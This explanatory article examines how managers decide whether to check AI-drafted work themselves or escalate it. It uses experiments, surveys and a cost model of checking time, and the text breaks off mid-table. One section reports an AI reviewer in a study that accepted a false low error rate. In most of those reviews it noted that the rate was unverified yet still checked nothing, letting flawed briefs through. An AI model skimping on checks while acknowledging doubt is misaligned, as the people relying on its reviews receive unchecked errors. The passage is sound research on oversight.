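# How supervisors of automated work choose between checking it themselves and asking for an outside check

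## What does a supervisor decide when automated work may be wrong?

Supervisors of automated work must decide how much checking the work needs before they release it. Automated work here means output from software, including generative AI, that a person must approve or answer for, such as budget documents that an AI system drafts and a finance manager must approve. The formal approval, or sign-off, releases the work and makes someone answerable for it.

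In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave finance managers this task in an experiment on oversight. In their scenario, a company is finalising the year's budget reports across several business units, and the manager has recently started using an AI tool that drafts them from earlier reports and planning guidelines. Suppose the manager opens the first draft and one unit's travel budget looks too high. It may be a mistake, or the unit may be planning more travel. The manager did not calculate the figure and cannot tell which without looking further.

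### The four options

The manager can approve the document as it stands, which takes no extra work on the day. If the figure is wrong, it causes problems later, first for whoever relies on the budget and then for the manager who signed it. The error can become a public embarrassment. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, give the example of Deloitte Australia, which formally apologised in October 2025 over a A$440,000 report for the federal government that contained multiple AI-generated errors.

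Self-review means that the manager checks the work personally before approving it, for example by tracing the travel figure back to the unit's own plan. This causes a short delay and uses up some of the time that the AI tool was supposed to save. It does little harm to the manager's standing, because nobody else needs to know that there was a doubt. HR Dive reported an estimate by Workday, an enterprise AI platform, that rework and low-quality output cancel almost 40% of the apparent productivity gain from AI. The estimate is only a rough guide to the time lost to self-review, because it comes from a vendor and rework includes more than checking.

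A second opinion is a judgement on the same work from another person or another AI model. Another model answers quickly and cheaply, but the manager still has to decide what to do if the two outputs disagree. A colleague has to spend working time on the review, and the manager has to wait until they are free. Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the managers' experiment that requests for extra review make a colleague's job harder. Asking for help could raise or lower the manager's standing, since it may look like prudence or an admission of weakness.

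The quality of the work sent to a colleague for checking also matters. Lockey and Gillespie cite a survey by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab on "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Recipients needed almost two hours on average to deal with each instance, and many came to see the sender as less reliable. The survey covered people who received poor work from their peers, not just those asked to review a draft. Still, a manager who asks a colleague to check a budget without reading it first risks the same reaction.

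An external audit is an examination by a body outside the organisation that produced or approved the work. It is usually the slowest and most expensive option, and it gives outsiders access to documents in which they may find more problems than the organisation expected. However, a board or regulator may trust an external auditor's judgement more than a colleague's. Hardly anyone would commission an audit over one travel budget, but it becomes realistic when the doubt concerns the whole system that drafts the budgets, or when a single error could do great damage.

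Escalation means passing work to another reviewer or a higher authority instead of settling it alone, and it includes both second opinions and external audits. Sending a draft back for correction is not one of these options, because a manager does that after a check has found a problem.

A supervisor can also use both options. A second opinion adds a check if the supervisor has carefully reviewed the work first, but if it replaces that review, it only passes the check to someone else. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, who led the managers' study, described the habit of skipping self-review this way: "They're just kind of kicking it down the road."

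### Two kinds of doubt

A manager who hesitates over a budget may doubt whether it is right. That doubt should grow with the difficulty of the task and the number of mistakes the tool that produced it has made before. A manager who has already checked the budget may also doubt whether the check was good enough, since they may have been tired or rushed, or may not know the unit's business well enough to recognise an implausible figure.

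These doubts can move in opposite directions. If a manager spends an hour on a draft budget and corrects four errors, the draft is better than it was, so there is less reason to doubt it. But finding four errors makes a fifth more plausible, and the manager may now wonder whether an hour was enough. A check that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, because the manager can't tell whether the draft is clean or the check missed its errors.

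Doubt about the work and doubt about one's own check also call for different responses. The first is a reason to look at the work, while the second is a reason to check it in a different way, say by recalculating the totals instead of rereading them, or to bring in somebody who knows what the manager does not. A supervisor who confuses the two may ask for help with a document that only needed reading, or may read the same page a third time when the check requires knowledge of the travel contract.

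Calibration is the match between how sure reviewers are of their checking and how well they did it. A well-calibrated manager is uneasy after weak checks and comfortable after strong ones, so unease is a useful sign of which documents have the most errors left for another reviewer to find.

### Counting errors in a batch of twenty drafts

In an invented example, the AI tool drafts twenty budgets. Five contain one error each, and the other fifteen are correct. The manager reads all twenty and flags four as wrong.

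| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager flags the draft | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Manager passes the draft | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error before anyone checks them, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, which is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The one correct draft that the manager flagged is a false alarm, and somebody will spend time confirming a correct figure. If nobody else looks at the batch, the two wrong drafts that the manager passed become escaped errors, meaning errors that get through every check and reach the people who use the budgets. Real documents may hold several errors each, so for them the catch rate counts errors instead of drafts, which is how Wiles and colleagues measure it.

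A good reviewer needs both a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate. A manager who flagged all twenty drafts would catch all five errors but raise fifteen false alarms, and the company still wouldn't know which budgets to fix. Approving all twenty unread would raise no false alarms but miss all five errors.

The same table shows how the two doubts are connected. Before the check, any given draft has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. Two of the sixteen drafts that the manager passed are wrong, so the check has halved the doubt about the work, to 1 in 8. If the manager had caught only one of the five errors, again with a single false alarm, four of the eighteen passed drafts would be wrong, or 22%, which is hardly better than no check. If the manager had caught four errors, one of the fifteen passed drafts would be wrong, or about 7%.

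In general, write *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly flags. The chance that a passed draft is still wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

With *e* at 25%, *c* at 60% and *f* at 1 in 15, this gives the 1 in 8 from the table. So for a given error rate, how much a clean check reassures a supervisor depends mostly on *c*, which is what the second kind of doubt is about.

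The manager cannot see *c*, only the right-hand column, which shows four drafts flagged and sixteen passed. Following up the flags will show that three were justified. The two errors among the passed drafts stay hidden until somebody downstream finds them, and until then the manager cannot know the true error rate or catch rate. Researchers get around this by planting errors in advance, as Wiles and colleagues did. A finance department that wants to know its own catch rate would have to do something similar.

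### How much automated work there is, and how often people check it

More supervisors face this choice than three years ago. In surveys by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees were using at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Only 10% of the adopters reported extensive use. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April 2026 Opinium poll of 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses, 34% of whom said that their organisation used AI in finance and accounting.

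*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, which the research group Epoch AI ran with the pollster Ipsos on a panel recruited by sampling home addresses. One in five said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Across the tasks in which AI played a part, workers used 66% of the outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This figure doesn't show how closely they checked the outputs, because someone can study a draft carefully and find little to change. Epoch AI also warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality.

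In the King's survey of 837 UK workers who use AI, 44% said they usually or always verify its output before using it, for instance by looking up the original sources. Another 31% said they sometimes do, and 25% said they rarely or never do. These figures are self-reported, and most people know which answer sounds responsible, so actual checking may well be rarer.

Such checks would often turn up problems. Among the same workers, 30% had come across factual errors in AI output they used, and 18% had come across made-up sources, quotes or statistics. These figures count people who ever ran into a problem, not the share of drafts that had one, so they aren't error rates like the one for the twenty drafts. Workers who never check also have fewer chances to notice a problem.

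Firms give a more reassuring picture. *AI Adoption Research*, updated in February 2026 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses. Interviewers called between February and May 2025, asking to speak to the person responsible for technology. Among the firms that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% reported a significant amount, and only 2% reported none. The DSIT and King's figures come from different years and different questions, so they are not directly comparable. One plausible explanation for the gap is that technology managers describe the procedure while workers describe what they do when they are busy.

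Sometimes the supervisor does not know that the work is automated. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November to January 2025, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Lockey and Gillespie, drawing on answers from 32,352 workers, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. These figures are older than those from King's but cover many more countries. They suggest that managers receive some drafts as a colleague's own work, with no warning that nobody has read them closely.

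### What a required approval leaves open

A common safeguard, known as a human in the loop, requires a person to approve the output before it takes effect. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that AI agents, software that can act by itself, need more than this. They examine three oversight practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent as it runs, and steering it.

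Wiles and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which requiring a manager's approval is not enough. An AI agent in an accounts department reads each incoming invoice, matches it to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo recommending whether to approve, reject or hold it. The agent cannot release a payment without a manager's sign-off. One manager opens the invoice and compares the amounts before approving it, while another reads only the recommendation. Unless the system also records what each manager opened, the approvals look identical afterwards.

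Wiles and colleagues describe the difference using two terms from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to approve, while real authority is effective control, which comes from initiative and from having the information. Both managers hold formal authority over the payment, but the one who only clicks to approve has given up real authority, so the company pays whatever the agent recommends.

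Sign-off is supposed to prevent this by attaching a name to the result. Wiles told HRD that she would probably read through an email ChatGPT had drafted for her before sending it, "because it has my name at the bottom". A budget approval also carries a name, but the manager may feel much less like its author, and the sign-off rule doesn't set how long to spend on it. A company that requires sign-off on all twenty drafts in the batch will get twenty approvals whether the manager catches three of the five errors or none. If the manager has to approve two hundred drafts in the same week, there is a tenth of the time for each, but every approval is still formally valid.

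## How many errors does a supervisor catch alone?

How many errors a supervisor catches alone depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US residents, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw one table and one figure at a time, were told that the figure came from an AI, and judged whether it was correct. But the researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that AI systems make on such tables, so they knew which were wrong.

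Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like a mix-up of two digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules on what counts as a company's emissions to catch, although every screen had a summary of those rules at the bottom. In one table, the figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, so a lack of knowledge led to false alarms as well as missed errors.

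A finance manager who knows the business would probably do better than participants who didn't know it and earned £1.95 for the task. But the participants' task was easier in some ways than a manager's, because they judged one figure at a time, with the source on the same screen, and had only ten tables to check.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A catch rate depends on both the reviewer's sensitivity and the reviewer's threshold, which signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, treats separately. The theory assumes that every draft looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty drafts tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so a correct travel budget can look more suspicious than a wrong one. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell faulty work from sound work, and it is higher when the groups overlap less. The threshold is how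 suspicious a draft must look before the reviewer flags it.

In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for correct drafts has its centre at 0 and the curve for faulty drafts has its centre at *d*′, which measures sensitivity. If the reviewer flags everything above a threshold *k*, the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *f* are

*c* = Φ(*d*′ − *k*) and *f* = Φ(−*k*),

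where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The manager who read the twenty budgets caught three of the five errors and wrongly flagged one of the fifteen correct drafts. Those rates give a *d*′ of about 1.75 and a threshold of about 1.5. If the manager were stricter with the next batch and lowered the threshold to 0.9, the catch rate would rise from 60% to 80%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 7% to 18%. In a batch of the same size and mix, the manager would catch four errors and raise almost three false alarms on average.

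To catch four errors with only one false alarm, the manager would need a *d*′ of about 2.3. That would take better knowledge of the business units or a better way of checking, because being stricter would not raise *d*′. A company whose reviewers start catching more errors should therefore also look at their false alarms before concluding that they have improved.

Beck and colleagues shifted the threshold for rejecting a figure with a small change to the form. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The group that had to type corrections rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

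Many approval systems make it harder to reject work than to approve it. If approving a budget takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, managers will probably let more errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which figures are wrong and another correct them.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The emissions task had many opportunities for this bias, since the evidence against a wrong figure was usually in the table just below. Some participants who accepted a figure from the wrong year may have trusted the AI over what they could see, while others may have misread the table. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many of the misses came from automation bias.

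The study's evidence on attitudes is more suggestive. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation, without knowing that it was connected to the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures by mistake, but they were still more accurate overall.

A sceptic can score higher without being better at telling correct figures from wrong ones, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong and suspicion is more likely to be right in such a batch. If a sceptic's lower threshold raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points, accuracy on those seven figures would rise by about 1.4 points. In a batch where only a quarter of the drafts are wrong, it would fall by five. The sceptic would still let fewer errors through, which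 may matter more to a company than overall accuracy, but colleagues would have to deal with more false alarms.

Complacency means checking a system less closely because it is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. They found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a manager who reads budgets between meetings is more likely to become complacent than someone who only reads budgets.

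Beck and colleagues tested whether a few early successes would make people trust the AI. For half of the participants the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This difference had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the remaining seven. But three figures are a very short track record, and the participants had no other task to attend to, so the result is weak evidence about how a manager would behave after using the same tool without trouble for a year.

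A survey of 319 knowledge workers comes closer to everyday work, though it relies on self-reports. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, collected 936 examples of AI use from people who used such tools at least once a week. The workers reported thinking critically, which included checking the output, in 59% of the examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of critical thinking. Workers were more likely to report thinking critically when they were confident in their own ability to do the task or evaluate the output.

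The survey doesn't show whether the unchecked work contained errors. People may well trust AI most on the tasks where it is most reliable, in which case checking less is a sensible use of time. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant" to such a simple task. That may have been a fair judgement, but the habit of not thinking critically about the output is dangerous when the tool is usually right and its occasional errors are serious.

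### When errors are rare

As an AI tool improves, its drafts contain fewer errors, which may make the remaining ones harder for a supervisor to catch. Much of the evidence comes from research on visual search, which psychologists took up partly because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, there are likely to be three or four cancers for every thousand women in North American breast screening.

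*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts laboratory work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Their catch rate fell from 93% to 70% simply because there was less to find.

Most of this drop comes from a higher threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign that researchers left less striking results unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons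 had usable data.

A higher threshold is reasonable to some extent. Suppose the manager with the 60% catch rate reads a thousand drafts, of which ten are wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, the manager would catch six errors and wrongly flag 66 correct drafts, so eleven out of every twelve flags would be false alarms. Anyone who follows up that many false alarms will start to ignore their weaker suspicions, but some real errors look no more suspicious than the false alarms.

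It is unclear how much of this carries over from pictures to budgets. In the laboratory, the shift was larger when participants learned after every search whether they had been right. Without feedback it was smaller, and in some sorting tasks it reversed, with people putting more borderline items in a category as it became rarer. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in many real workplaces. A supervisor gets partial feedback, since following up a flag exposes a false alarm but a missed error may never come to light. I expect this makes supervisors flag less, but comparing full feedback with none cannot show whether it does.

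Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. They tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than telling people to be suspicious.

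*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group has tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one helped participants find more rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts lowered the threshold for reporting a target without improving sensitivity. A finance department could imitate this by mixing drafts with planted errors into the manager's queue, but it should expect more false alarms too.

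### Polished text

Spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences used to warn readers that a draft needed work. AI removes them without necessarily improving what the draft proposes. Atlassian, which sells software for teamwork, ran an experiment on this with 903 knowledge workers. Each reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It would set up a self-help site with no plan for getting employees to use it, and would measure success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests.

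Reviewers who received an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second than those who received the unpolished version. Atlassian doesn't report what share of reviewers caught each flaw, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. A 22% fall could be from 80% to 62%, or from 10% to 8%. A language model coded the reviewers' written answers, which may also have introduced errors.

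Atlassian suggests that readers check a polished document less carefully because it looks finished. A third version of the proposal gives this some support. It had the same polish but carried the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback, and the label removed almost all of the effect. However, reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version than on the rough one, so they don't seem to have been skimming a text they trusted. The business language may have made the argument harder to follow.

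Managers in the study found the flaws about as often in polished proposals as in unpolished ones. That is encouraging for companies that rely on managers to review drafts, but the proposal had two basic flaws in its logic, and experience helps most with documents like that. It helps less in spotting a wrong number in a well-formatted budget.

### Time pressure

Careful checking is slow. Participants in the emissions experiment averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. At 50 seconds a figure, a budget with thirty figures would take 25 minutes to check, and two hundred such budgets would take more than 80 hours. Even a conscientious manager who has to approve them all within a week will skip most of the figures.

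In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 44 of the 319 workers mentioned lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically about AI output. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time. Another 11 said that checking was not part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the verification to others on the team, which works only if those colleagues know that nobody has checked it yet.

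Taking more time does not reliably make a supervisor more accurate. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time participants spent and their accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, slower participants caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so these results do not show how a deadline would affect them. On time pressure, Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. How long a supervisor should spend on a check also depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

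### Do expertise, source links and tests help?

A qualified supervisor with good tools might catch far more errors than the people in these experiments, who were arguably in a poor position to check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Expertise makes the overseer more capable, while source links and tests make errors easier to detect.

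Expertise should help most when the rule is on the screen but few people understand how to apply it, as with the errors that only 31% of participants caught. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 workers described difficulties in inspecting AI output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. But expertise doesn't seem to stop people from missing a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their thresholds shifted, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect among trained radiologists and US airport security officers.

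A link to the source saves the supervisor from having to search for it. The emissions task gives a rough idea of how many errors a supervisor could still miss. Participants had the source in front of them and still missed 18% of the digit errors and about 23% of the figures from the wrong cell. A link also helps only if someone opens it. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 23 workers described checking the sources that the AI cited, while 114 described comparing its output with outside sources or their own knowledge.

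Tests are the strongest part of the reply because they automate some of the checking. Several workers in the survey checked AI-written code by running it. In a budget, a formula that recalculates the totals will find every sum that doesn't add up, no matter how many drafts came before, how rare the errors are or how well the document reads. But a test finds only the kind of error it was designed to find. The totals can be correct in a budget that uses last year's staff numbers, and a manager who sees that the draft has passed its tests may be less inclined to ask where those numbers came from.

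Explanations from the AI are less certain to help. Beck and colleagues cite research by Spitzer and colleagues (2024) in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Making people think before they see the answer looks more promising. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's output reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. A manager could do something similar by writing down a rough travel budget for each unit before opening the draft.

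In the emissions experiment, half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants were already doing their best at a task that was too hard for some of them. Rewards did help in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, where people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. This may be because people can look harder for a target they would recognise, whereas a bonus doesn't help them learn the accounting rules for purchased electricity in the middle of a task.

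## When does another check repay its cost?

Another check is worth making when it takes less time than it saves by finding errors before they do damage. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, works out how much checking this justifies. It builds on the theory of search that Bernard Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946, about how much effort to spend looking in a place where the target may not be.

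### How long to check a draft

The model counts every cost in minutes of working time, whoever spends them. It has five quantities:

- *q* is the error rate, which the earlier formula called *e*.
- *V* is the number of minutes that the supervisor spends checking the draft.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes the supervisor needs to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error that the supervisor finds.
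- *c* is the time it takes to deal with an escaped error, which is longer than *R*.

Koopman's formula applies to someone who looks steadily without knowing where the error is, so that an error still unfound is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first. The catch rate after *V* minutes is then

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. If κ is 5 minutes, the supervisor catches 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

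After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the supervisor has not found is *q* exp(−*V*/κ). If there is such an error, another minute has roughly a 1 in κ chance of finding it, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The extra minute is worth spending as long as

*q* exp(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ > 1.

The supervisor should therefore go on until the chance of an unfound error has fallen to

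*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

If the error rate is below *q*† to begin with, checking does not pay at all. Otherwise the best checking time is

κ ln(*q*/*q*†),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lijo's example sets κ at 5, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold *q*† is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If the AI tool gets 10% of its drafts wrong, the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The total time in this table includes checking, repairs and escaped errors.

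| Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 63% | 37 | 28 |
| 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.8 | 22 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 31 |

A manager who is unsure when to stop checking is better off going on a little too long than stopping too early. Compared with stopping at the best time, checking for 20 minutes loses about 4 minutes per draft, while stopping after 5 minutes loses about 9.

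The model allows for only one error per draft and no false alarms, and it assumes the supervisor decides in advance how long to read. Lijo did not measure *c*, so a company would have to estimate what its own escaped errors cost.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, independently derived essentially the same rule, but they use each draft's apparent risk of error instead of the average error rate. With Lijo's numbers, their rule gives about 18 minutes of checking to a budget that looks 30% likely to be wrong and about 4 minutes to a routine one with a 2% risk. It also puts a higher value on each minute of the reviewer's time when other work is waiting, so busy reviewers have good reason to check less.

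### Why a better tool saves time first

If the company replaces its AI tool with one that gets only 2% of drafts wrong instead of 10%, the manager should check for about 4 minutes instead of 12. But 0.85% of budgets still go out with an error, because in both cases the manager stops when the remaining risk reaches *q*†. That share falls only when the tool's error rate drops below 0.85%. The manager then no longer checks drafts at all, so every error the tool makes goes out.

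With the better tool, the manager's catch rate falls from 92% to 58%, similar to the drop in the experiments on rare targets. The model shows that some of this decline can be sensible, because a long search for something unlikely wastes time.

Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape. If links to the source documents cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to about 0.42%. With the original tool, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to 8, and half as many errors escape. Higher stakes also lower the threshold, but they increase the best checking time.

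The escape rate is constant under Koopman's formula, but when Lijo tried other formulas for how quickly people find errors, it changed as the tool improved. The emissions experiment is another reason for caution. Its slower participants also raised more false alarms, so extra time may produce false alarms as well as real finds.

### What over-trust costs

Suppose the manager believes that the tool gets 1% of drafts wrong when the true figure is 10%. The manager then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The manager spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, including repairs, but the total time per draft rises by 33.5 minutes because somebody has to deal with the extra errors.

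In general, a supervisor who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* adds

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes to the total cost of each draft, provided that the supervisor still does some checking. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten costs only about 7 minutes, because the extra checking at least catches a few more errors. A supervisor who has to guess should therefore guess high.

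This part of the model holds more generally than the constant escape rate. Lijo proves that a supervisor who thinks errors are rarer never has reason to check longer, whatever the formula for finding errors, so over-trust can speed up the work but can't improve it.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, for instance by swapping digits or using another company's number. The reviewer could look up one line of the filings at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

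When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of the 120 reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, just over half of the reviews were full checks, and at 10% and above, all of them were. This all-or-nothing checking was slightly wasteful, since a single lookup was enough to catch about a third of the planted errors.

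Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts of which 30% were wrong and told it that 3% were. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure was 22.5% rather than zero. By the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it wrote that the 3% rate was unverified but still checked nothing.

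The experiment supports the prediction about over-trust for one AI model on one kind of task. That model was given the costs in its instructions and often wrote out the comparison before deciding, whereas a manager has to guess what an escaped error costs. A full check caught every planted error, so the experiment could not show whether escaped errors stay constant as a tool improves. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not register them with an outside body, and used Claude to help run the experiment and write the paper.

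An older experiment suggests that people may adjust their checking less than they should under the model. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards and varied the share of faulty boards and the costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, which was optimal under the model they were testing. But when the students were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched. Ten students are too few to settle the question, but if managers behave the same way, giving them an accurate error rate may not be enough to change how long they check.

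### How many clean audits before checking can stop?

A supervisor can stop checking once the tool's error rate is below *q*†, but first has to find out what that rate is. A run of correct drafts may be luck. If the error rate were exactly *q*†, the chance of *k* correct drafts in a row would be (1 − *q*†)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *k* is about 3/*q*†. With *q*† at 0.85%, the manager has to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold.

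These audits have to be much more thorough than an ordinary check. If the manager catches only 60% of errors, 352 apparently clean drafts show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%, which is still high enough to make checking worthwhile. Auditing a budget with thirty figures might take 25 minutes, so 352 audits would take almost 150 hours. That may be worthwhile for a tool that drafts thousands of budgets a year, but a department with twenty budgets will probably never have enough evidence to stop checking. The count also applies only to the kind of task audited, so clean travel budgets are little evidence about staffing budgets.

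Sometimes an error count shows that a review is unnecessary. The AI model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. Checking those briefs was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify ending the checks. In one comparison, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

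### What is a second reviewer worth?

The same prices can show what a second reviewer is worth. In an invented example that is not from Lijo's paper, an AI tool drafts 1,000 budgets, 100 of them faulty. The supervisor catches 60 of the faulty ones and raises no false alarms. Of the 940 drafts that still look clean, 40 are faulty, or about 4.3%. This is five times *q*†, so another check could still be worth its cost.

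A second reviewer who catches 60% of the remaining errors finds 24 of them. Each error caught saves 590 minutes, so the total saving averages about 15 minutes for each of the 940 drafts. If the second reviewer catches only 30%, perhaps because both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the average saving is about 7.5 minutes a draft.

The second opinion is worthwhile if these savings exceed the colleague's reading time, the supervisor's time spent explaining and any delay. With these figures, false alarms make little difference. If the colleague wrongly flagged one in fifteen of the 900 correct drafts and each false alarm took 10 minutes to clear up, they would add about 0.6 minutes a draft. The time lost to each escaped error matters far more. If it were 60 minutes instead of 600, even the better colleague would save little more than a minute a draft.

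The supervisor could also have checked for longer. With κ at 5 minutes, catching 60% of the errors takes only 4.6 minutes, well short of the 12 that the model gives. By Koopman's formula, another 4.6 minutes would catch 60% of the remaining errors, or 24, which is as many as the better colleague finds. The supervisor already knows the document and needs no briefing, so checking for longer costs less than asking the colleague, unless the colleague's time is much cheaper.

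### Errors that the supervisor cannot see

Escalation has a stronger case when some errors would stay invisible to the supervisor however long the search. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for these by adding a floor to the formula. In Lijo's notation, the chance that a draft contains an unfound error after *V* minutes becomes

*q*₀ + (*q* − *q*₀) exp(−*V*/κ),

where *q*₀ is the share of drafts with an error that the supervisor cannot find.

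Suppose that 30 of the 100 faulty budgets have errors of this kind. The supervisor now needs 9.7 minutes a draft to catch 60 of the other 70. As before, 40 errors remain in 940 drafts, but the supervisor can find only 10 of them. This table shows what each option finds in another 4.6 minutes a draft, and how much time that saves before subtracting the time spent on the check.

| Who checks the 940 drafts | If the supervisor can see every error | If 30 errors are invisible to the supervisor |
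|---|---|---|
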